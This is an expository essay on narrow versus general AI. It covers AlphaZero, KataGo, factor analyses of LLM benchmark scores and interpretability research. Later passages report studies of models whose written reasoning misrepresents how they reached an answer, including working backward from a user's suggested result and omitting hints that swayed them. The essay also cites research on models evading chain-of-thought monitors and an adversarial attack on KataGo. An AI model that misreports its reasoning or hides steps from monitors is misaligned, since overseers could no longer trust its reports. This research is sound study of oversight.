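AlphaZero beat Stockfish with about a thousandth of the search, so a learned sense of which moves are worth examining can replace a great deal of calculation. Stockfish's developers adopted the idea in 2020, when they added a neural network. AlphaZero is more like a human master than Deep Blue was, though it still examined several hundred thousand times as many positions a second as Gobet's masters did.

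The network's knowledge of chess also overlaps with people's. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a simple formula can extract a human chess concept from the numbers inside the network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that this works for many concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Some chess ideas are apparently useful enough that very different learners find them.

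The word "general" in the title of the 2017 paper describes the training method. The same method worked for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but each game needed its own network and its own training, which VentureBeat reported took nine hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess network can't play Go. Even a small change to a game can greatly weaken a system of this kind. One more recent network plays ordinary chess without any search at about 2750 Elo, which is grandmaster level. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, its play drops closer to an amateur's, while human grandmasters still play at grandmaster level even though they find the game harder too.

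### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to people.

The researchers treated a concept as a weighted sum of a few of the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. This sum had to stay higher along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along the worse lines it rejected. For each set of examples, a computer searched for the smallest weights that met this condition.

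The search produced many candidate concepts, but Schut and colleagues expected a lot of them to be familiar or to apply to only one position, so they filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for the concept better than patterns in grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

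Four of the world's top grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation of the concepts or names for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
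|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but this pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

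Four people and about a hundred puzzles are very little evidence, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. The researchers had a good control for the early version of AlphaZero, which improved less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They had no similar comparison for the grandmasters, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

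If the gains are real, human experts can learn some of what a machine discovers by very unhuman means. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody has put the concepts properly into words. Schut and colleagues say it is difficult even to label them without oversimplifying. The grandmasters also learned what to look for but not how to search as AlphaZero does, since no person can examine 60,000 positions a second. Chess is also a favourable case, because a grandmaster can play through AlphaZero's line and see that it works. In many other fields, an expert would have no quick way to check what a machine had found.

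### How amateurs could beat a superhuman Go program

A narrow system can also have weaknesses in its own specialty. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for them in KataGo, a Go program built on AlphaZero's methods and stronger than any person. They trained a second program solely to beat it. Amateurs could defeat this attacker, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

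The attacking program let KataGo, another Go program, build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. In Go, a surrounded group is captured when it has no empty neighbouring points left. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring, although a moderately good human player would have noticed it earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

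KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. In 2024 a follow-up study by some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Newly trained attackers still beat all three.

These results are several years old and concern one family of programs, but they show that a program can be better than every human opponent at a game without fully grasping one of its basic principles. KataGo learned from games against itself, which presumably contained few rings of this kind. A person who lost a game this way would watch for the ring in the next one, but KataGo's network doesn't change while it plays, so the same trick kept working, in 14 out of 15 games.

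### What a general system can do that a narrow one can't

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish narrow systems from general ones by who chooses the tasks. A narrow system performs only the tasks that its engineers chose in advance and trained it for. Adding more tasks doesn't make it general, since it still can't do anything its engineers didn't think of. A general system accepts tasks its designers never imagined, so there must be some way to tell it what a new task is. AlphaZero only takes in a board and returns a move, so there is no way to ask it to lose on purpose or to explain the rules to a child.

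An LLM takes instructions in ordinary language. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow", and suggest asking a model for some. Because the word is new, the model has to infer the task from the description. A user can also replace the description with a few example questions and answers. Researchers call both methods in-context learning because the model learns the task from the text in its prompt.

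A general system must be able to transfer what it already knows to a new task, as a knowledge of spelling and of opposites transfers to equiantonyms. Being able to describe any task to a system is not enough, because it may still be unable to do the task. The chess network's knowledge did not transfer when someone shuffled the pieces.

It also matters whether the system keeps what it learns. In-context learning usually doesn't change the network's weights, so the new skill is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. A six-year-old who learns a card game on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. Notes and stored conversations partly make up for this, but reading about a skill is often a poor substitute for having practised it. LLMs are much more general than AlphaZero in the tasks they accept, but their advantage in learning during use is smaller.

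Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the LLMs of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one, although it was slow and unreliable. The comparison is fair for the range of tasks, but it gives less support to their claim that the models could "perform competently" at almost any information task a person can do in words, because the essay concedes that they made simple arithmetic mistakes. They also warn that a model's exam results can mislead, because developers may have tuned it to that type of question.

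### Why predicting text might lead to everything else

Developers first train an LLM on the single task of predicting the next word, which makes it look as narrow as a chess engine. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task is special because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. To predict the last word of "she paid for three coffees at four euros each with a twenty and got back eight", a model needs some arithmetic and some knowledge of what happens in a café. Text covers nearly every subject people care about, so a good enough predictor needs some knowledge of nearly all of them. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that has mastered it can go on to master everything else.

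He acknowledges that people with aphasia can lose language but still do arithmetic. He thinks LLMs are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated. LLMs can also extend their range by calling on other programs where they are weak.

The argument shows what a *perfect* predictor would need. A real one can do well with shortcuts, such as having seen the café sentence before, so the argument alone can't establish how much an LLM knows. The better evidence is that these models are useful for many tasks nobody trained them for. What a model can learn from text is also limited. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that such models can in principle handle any kind of sense or movement once engineers convert it into a suitable sequence, but in 2023 much of this had yet to be shown in practice.

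Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need vast computing power to answer the simplest question, or the whole internet to learn from. He thinks it would be more compact than we are and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Taken literally, this standard rules out people too. The milder objection that LLMs learn less efficiently than people is harder to answer. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that an LLM takes in, so by Chollet's measure, which divides skill by experience, the LLM could score poorly even though it can do more tasks than any child.

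Ben Goertzel, who had been using OpenAI's Astra, told Musser in September 2026 that it did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a system that can do all the tasks his work involves is already fairly general, whether or not it is original. Originality has more to do with a system's highest level of ability, and mathematics is the best place to test that because it is usually clear whether an answer is right.

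### Specialists and generalists in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two special-purpose systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof, which learned by a method descended from AlphaZero's, wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some problems took them up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

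A year later, general models did better. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit. Google had prepared its model by training it further on worked solutions and giving it some general hints about Olympiad problems. Still, the same kind of model could draft a letter or debug a program, which AlphaProof could not.

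On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Goertzel may well be right that Astra, as he used it, only did faster what he could have done himself, but it would be hard to say the same of this result. It is less certain how much of the original idea came from the machines. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

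Specialised systems had worked well in chess for decades, but general systems overtook them at proving theorems. One likely reason is that chess is closed. Everything that matters is on 64 squares, and a machine can generate as many practice games as it needs. A proof can draw on any branch of mathematics, and much of what mathematicians know about which approaches are promising exists only as prose. A system that has learned from that prose has an advantage that is hard to build into a specialist. A specialised program still checks the proof step by step, and one reason to trust it is that it is about as narrow as a program can be.

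### Could a collection of narrow services be enough?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability doesn't require a general machine. Most people who worried about advanced AI imagined a single agent that could learn anything and pursued its own goals. Drexler pointed out that in practice developers improve AI through research, which consists of fairly specific tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network, training it and testing the result. Engineers could automate these tasks one at a time, with a separate service for each.

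Together, the services could then build a new service for any task that came up, such as translating Basque or designing bridges. The collection could do whatever a general agent could, including learn new things, even if no part of it was general or had long-term goals. In the same way, a city can do brain surgery and repair violins even though no single resident can do both.

LLMs that call tools are a partial test of this idea. A model can use a calculator to multiply two long numbers, or send a proof to a checker. It can also send a chess position to Stockfish, which takes much less computation than working through millions of positions in words. In each case, the narrow service does the job better than the general model would, roughly as Drexler expected.

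But something has to understand the request, decide which tool would help, put the question in the right form and notice when the answer makes no sense. In today's systems an LLM does this, and it can do it for almost any subject because it is general. Developers have also found it easier to train one model on nearly everything than to build a separate service for each task, because much of what the model learns for one task helps with others. Drexler was right that a collection can be more capable than its parts, but his model has done less well as a forecast that engineers would achieve this without a general part.

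The way people use LLMs is closer to Drexler's picture. Many agents get a limited job and a budget, and stop when they finish. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes resemble a large organisation more than a single mind, even if each agent could have done many other jobs. Most of an LLM's learning also takes place in the developer's research programme and not while people use it, a separation Drexler had emphasised.

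His argument could also still be right about what is possible, since nothing rules out a collection of narrow services that covers every task people do. Whether such a collection would have general intelligence, in the sense of an ability to learn, depends on who builds the missing service when a new task comes up. If people build it, they are supplying the intelligence, much as Block's programmers did when they wrote Aunt Bertha's replies. To have that ability itself, the collection would have to build its own new services. The services that did the building would need to understand tasks nobody had described to them before, which is hard to do while remaining narrow.

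## Do the scores of AI models show one general ability?

Researchers can look for a general ability in AI models much as Spearman looked for one in schoolboys, treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as an exam. This tests for general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, a common factor behind differences in scores. A group of weak models could show such a factor as clearly as a group of strong ones.

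AI models are convenient test subjects because they can answer ten thousand questions in a row without tiring. But they are an unusual population compared with schoolchildren. Developers routinely design models to beat earlier ones on particular tests and make new models by slightly adjusting copies of existing ones.

### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks. The largest model had over a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the smallest. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors accounted for 82% of the differences between models: comprehension, reasoning, and "language modelling", which is how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with 29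 models, but a second method better suited to small samples found much the same three factors.

The three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could reappear in a factor analysis of the factors themselves, as it did with Thurstone's seven abilities. The results for instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, are a better reason to doubt a single ability. Models that had received it tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on predicting text, which is hard to explain if one ability lay behind both.

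*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much bigger sample. Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The models were scored on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores.

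Part of this gap between models and people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a human battery, with nothing on spatial ability, and three of the knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing. A single factor didn't fit the scores well, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading and make allowances for three pairs of tests that were too alike.

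They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) had argued for achievement, because of how developers train and test their models. This is close to Chollet's objection to measuring skill, since scores don't show how much practice went into them.

Studies of newer models have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, even though one might expect more variety in creative tasks. The positive manifold in AI models is now well established, but its cause is much less clear.

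### How progress alone can produce a general factor

Suppose that translating and playing chess have nothing to do with each other. Four models come out in 2025 and four in 2026, and every 2026 model is 30 points better at both because developers have improved everything:

| Model | Year | Translation | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 2025 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 40 |
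| D | 2025 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 70 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 90 |
| G | 2026 | 90 | 70 |
| H | 2026 | 90 | 90 |

Within either year the correlation is zero, so a 2025 model that translates well is no more likely to be good at chess than one that translates badly. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.69, and a principal component analysis would find a general component that explains 85% of the variance. If we subtract each year's average from its models' scores, the correlation disappears.

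Size can have the same effect as date. If larger models are better at both skills, a sample that mixes small and large models will show a correlation even if there is none among models of equal size.

### Removing size and date

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested how much of the general factor is due to model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzle sets shared, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict the score on each set from model size, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curve didn't explain. Removing the effect of size in this way lowered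 the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, the leading component's share of the total variance would fall from about 66% to 51%.

Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size, which seems too strong. Size explains only about half of the factor, and the average correlation between test scores, 0.48, is as high as psychologists find in people.

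He also built a model in which size influences several underlying abilities. Instead of a single dominant factor, it had two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Almost the same split appeared when he left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%, so accounting for size does not seem to be what split the general factor.

Researchers can't use this method for the leading commercial models, because companies mostly don't publish the models' sizes. They use the release date instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this for 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks. The leading component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores at first, and 77% after the analysis removed the upward trend over time. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive.

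*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as how long it may reason. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include and 96 had all 12. Among those 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the leading component explained 79.4% of the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the differences on the main factor.

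Removing the date trend lowered that factor's portion of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty is very large, however, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Zhu had committed himself in advance to a threshold of 15 points, missed it by a tenth of a point and reported a failure. (He had chosen 15 because he had misread Kearns's 72% and 41% as the effect of removing size, which he has since corrected.)

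The general factor therefore gets weaker after these adjustments but doesn't disappear, unlike in the example with translation and chess. Among models of the same size, or from the same months, those that do better on one test still tend to do better on the others.

It is also debatable whether researchers should remove the effects of size and date. If newer models are better at everything because developers have improved a general ability, removing the effect of date would also remove most of the differences in that ability. Zhu makes this point about his own adjustment, which removes real progress along with anything that merely happened to change over the same period. The adjusted figures show only whether the scores still correlate after accounting for a model's age or size.

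### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gets its title from a change over time. It divides models into four periods and analyses each one separately, using a benchmark of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of programming:

| Period | Models | Share of the leading component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
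| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. On the paper's interpretation, all the companies had been using the same method, larger networks and more data, and their models improved in step. The companies then began to specialise, and skills that had risen together no longer did so.

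This may be what happened, but the 64% is hardly evidence for it. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the leading component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average. The paper acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a test. Its better comparison uses five benchmarks and the two middle periods, between which the share falls from 92% to 77%. With seven models in each period, a drop that large could easily be chance.

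The correlations may also have shrunk because the best models were close to full marks on some benchmarks by late 2024. When every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences come largely from luck and mistakes in the answer key, so the scores become less correlated even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as ever.

The paper's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain between benchmarks after subtracting the leading component. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, which the paper interprets as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the correlations would average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the leading component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so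 if some are positive, others must be negative. Which benchmarks still go together is more informative. Competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic goes with programming, which suggests two weaker groupings beneath the general factor.

Zhu's snapshot is nearly two years newer than the start of the last period and includes many more models. A single component still accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. Including models from different dates raises that figure, but reasoning models don't seem to have split the general factor.

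A wider problem with using the strength of this factor to measure progress towards AGI is that it can fall while models improve. Gignac and Szodorai propose that AGI should mean the variance that AI systems' performances share. Between the two middle periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, but the leading component's share of the variance fell. By their definition, general intelligence decreased even though the typical model did better on the tasks.

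### Why researchers count one, three, five or eight factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Comparison with random data | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Comparison with random data | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance target | 8 |
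| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Comparison with random data | 1 |

Researchers can extract as many components as there are tests, so they need a rule for when to stop. The rules rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much variance a component accounts for, in units of one test's variance. In Zhu's data, the first component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, so it accounts for as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, while the second has an eigenvalue of 0.91.

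Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more of the variation in scores than a single test would. This can keep too many, since even random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would produce more than a dozen such components. Parallel analysis is stricter. It generates many sets of random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than those of nearly all its random counterparts. Zhu's second component would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to pass. A third kind of rule adds factors only while they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. A common version of this rule gives four factors on Zhu's data.

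Parallel analysis also keeps more factors as the sample grows, because random patterns get weaker and small real ones become detectable. This is probably one reason Kearns, with thousands of models, kept five factors while Zhu kept one. The two results are compatible, since four of Kearns's five factors could be real but minor.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measure how well a model predicts text, and these formed a separate factor. A study without such tasks can't find that factor. Similarly, tests that consist only of written questions with short answers will miss whatever distinguishes models that are good at long projects.

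Scores are more likely to show a single factor when the models tested range widely in ability. If toddlers and professors took the same exams, the professors would do better on every one, and nearly all the other differences would look trivial. Leaderboards that list tiny experimental networks beside the best commercial models have a similar problem. They also list many slight variants of the same few models, which makes the sample seem larger than it is.

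The percentages aren't always comparable. The 66% in Ilić and Gignac's study is a share of all the variance in the scores, while Kearns's 72% is a share of only the variance that the tests have in common. If an analyst extracts a single factor, a figure calculated Kearns's way is 100% by definition.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on the scores of more than 4,000 models. They favour a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark. Letting the separate factors correlate fitted the existing data slightly better but predicted held-back answers much worse. That version ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the simpler version. So extra factors can improve the fit by describing chance patterns in the data. A structure with six unrelated abilities and no general factor also reached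 95%, but it failed mainly because it couldn't account for the correlations between benchmarks.

### What a single score can predict

If one factor dominates, a single number should be enough to sum up a model's ability. Anson Ho and colleagues developed such a measure in 2025, and it became the capability scale of the research group Epoch AI. According to Zhu, they placed 179 models on a single scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They had to combine benchmarks because old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each of them.

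On a scale of this kind, each model has a level of capability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the achievable marks, and a more capable model should get more. The scale can therefore predict a model's score on a benchmark the model has never taken. But because it gives each model only one number for all its talents, it can't predict that a particular talent will help a model do better on one of two equally hard benchmarks.

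Zhu's study suggests how much this leaves out, although he used a plain average of scores instead of Epoch's scale. Four of his benchmarks imitate paid work, such as producing professional documents or handling a bank's customer requests. He predicted the scores on each of these from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%.

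The improvement is small, but with a weighted sum, the kind of formula that predicted best, it is unlikely to be due to chance. With two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average beat the three factors. The result suggests that models differ in more than one way, but it doesn't show that paid work takes a separate ability, because the three factors also helped to predict the eight academic and technical benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept only one factor in the same data, but a second dimension can be too weak to pass that test and still improve a prediction.

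Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) had used a similar method to make predictions. As Kearns describes it, they reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They then used only weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks. Their predictions were more accurate than forecasts based on size or computing power.

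These predictions all use scores on one set of benchmarks to estimate scores on another. A buyer who wants to know whether a model will do her company's accounts can't find out from high correlations among benchmarks.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Developers often assume it, and describe a high score on a set of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". Zhu cites Andrew Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

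Psychologists check whether tests of the same ability correlate strongly, and whether they correlate *more* strongly with one another than with tests of something else. The correlations in Ilić and Gignac's table fail the second check rather badly. Scores on European history correlate at 0.94 with scores on questions about health. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two groups of questions from the same test of elementary mathematics. Both groups were short, and the average model scored only a little better than it would by guessing, which would weaken any correlation. But Spearman's correction for unreliable tests raises the figure only to about 0.44.

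In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, a benchmark of truthfulness and another of social bias belonged with the mathematics problems on the reasoning factor. A company that reported progress on either might mainly have built a better reasoner. (This was in 2023, and the benchmarks might group differently for today's models.)

Scores can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Kearns notes that some models saw the test questions during training, some answer keys contain mistakes, and some companies publish only their better results. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can noticeably change a model's score, even though the arithmetic is the same. Some of these faults could contribute to the general factor. If a developer trains a model on many popular benchmarks, the model's scores on all of them will rise together, and the correlations will look like evidence of a general ability.

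### Which theory of *g* fits the models?

For AI models, unlike brains, we already know one thing that raises scores on almost every test. Google trained PaLM 2 at several sizes, and Ilić and Gignac report that the larger versions did better, though not evenly, over 27 benchmarks. Since Google chose the sizes, this is an experiment and not just a correlation. In that respect, size resembles the kind of causal *g* Jensen was looking for when he proposed processing speed.

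A larger network might score higher because it is better at reasoning in general, or just because it has room for more separate facts and tricks. The second possibility is almost exactly Thomson's theory, with facts and tricks as the bonds. The strong link between history and health fits this too, if both tests mostly measure how much a model has learned from its training text. However, one finding is weak evidence that the general factor includes something besides stored knowledge. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor continued to rise slowly up to 80 billion parameters, while the factor for knowledge and reading stopped rising at around 15 billion.

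Instruction tuning looks more like process overlap. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand the question and answer in the right form. A model that is bad at this will lose marks in law, chemistry and arithmetic, however much it knows, just as weak attention lowers a person's scores on many kinds of test in Kovacs and Conway's theory. That would explain why tuned models did worse on only one group of tasks, predicting ordinary text, which involves no instructions.

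Zhu and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describe smaller factors beneath the general one. These factors resemble the broad abilities in the hierarchy that most psychologists use, but they are probably less stable than the human abilities because developers can change them. If several companies trained separate models for law and for mathematics, the correlation between scores in those subjects would fall, even if no one had learned anything new about the nature of intelligence.

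Mutualism is the hardest theory to assess from these studies because they all compare finished models. If it were true of models, learning to program, for example, might later make a model better at logic. To test mutualism, researchers would have to measure a single model's skills throughout its training, or train two copies that differ only in whether their training data includes code. Psychologists can't raise the same child both with and without arithmetic, but an experiment of this kind is feasible with models of moderate size.

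## Do today's AI models reason as people do?

Training two copies of a model on different data could show which skills help one another, but not how either copy reaches its answers. To find that out, researchers trace what happens inside a network, study its mistakes, or observe how it learns something new.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

LLMs can add even though no engineer writes a rule for addition into them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret, such as one that becomes active when a number ends in 9. They then worked out which parts had influenced which others in producing a particular answer.

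Given 36 + 59, the model followed two routes at once. One used the rough sizes of the numbers and gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since the model had in effect memorised that a 6 plus a 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the trace showed no carrying. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which mostly describe the schoolbook method. Its ability to add developed separately, through millions of small adjustments that made the right number more likely to come next.

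People don't always carry the 1 either. Many would add 60 instead of 59, get 96 and subtract 1. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. So giving a false account of one's own thinking doesn't show that a mind is inhuman. The two-route method is better evidence of a difference, though only a modest one.

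Other traces look more like ordinary reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated parts that represented Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the middle step helped produce the answer. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even then.

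### Can we trust a model's written reasoning?

Most leading models now write out a chain of steps before they answer. Each piece of text a model writes goes back into the network as input, so the steps can help it as working on paper helps a person. But a model can also write steps that look like reasoning when something else has already determined its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4, as if it had worked the answer out. A trace of the model's internal computation showed that it had started from the 4 and divided by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. On an easier problem that it could solve, its written steps matched the trace.

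Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something important. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Length was not a sign of honesty, since the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it.

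These hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a model can't do a task without written steps, it has to put the important steps where a reader can see them. The researchers found that models needed a lot of help to hide those steps. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard problems than on easy ones. Similarly, a student can invent a story about how she knew that seven eights are 56, but she can hardly do a page of algebra without writing down the steps she used.

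### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers can also check whether a model found the rule they had in mind. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using simple grid puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid, as in Chollet's ARC benchmark. Models and people also had to write down the rule.

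Suppose that in every example the top shape disappears, and the top shape also has the colour with the highest code number. A person sees shapes and colours and will say "remove the top one". A model that receives the grid as a table of numbers may use the rule "remove the highest number" instead. Either rule can solve the puzzle, but the second will fail as soon as somebody recolours the shapes.

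The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied on such shortcuts considerably more often than people's did. With pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their rules captured the intended idea, which they then failed to apply. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas with text and understated it with pictures. These results call for some caution because a written rule may be no more accurate than Claude's story about carrying the 1, although people's written rules have the same problem.

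Shortcuts can matter a great deal outside puzzles. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay Mitchell published in The Yale Review in June 2026, describes a neural network that was very good at judging from photographs whether a skin lesion was malignant. The network relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions because doctors often lay one beside a lesion that worries them.

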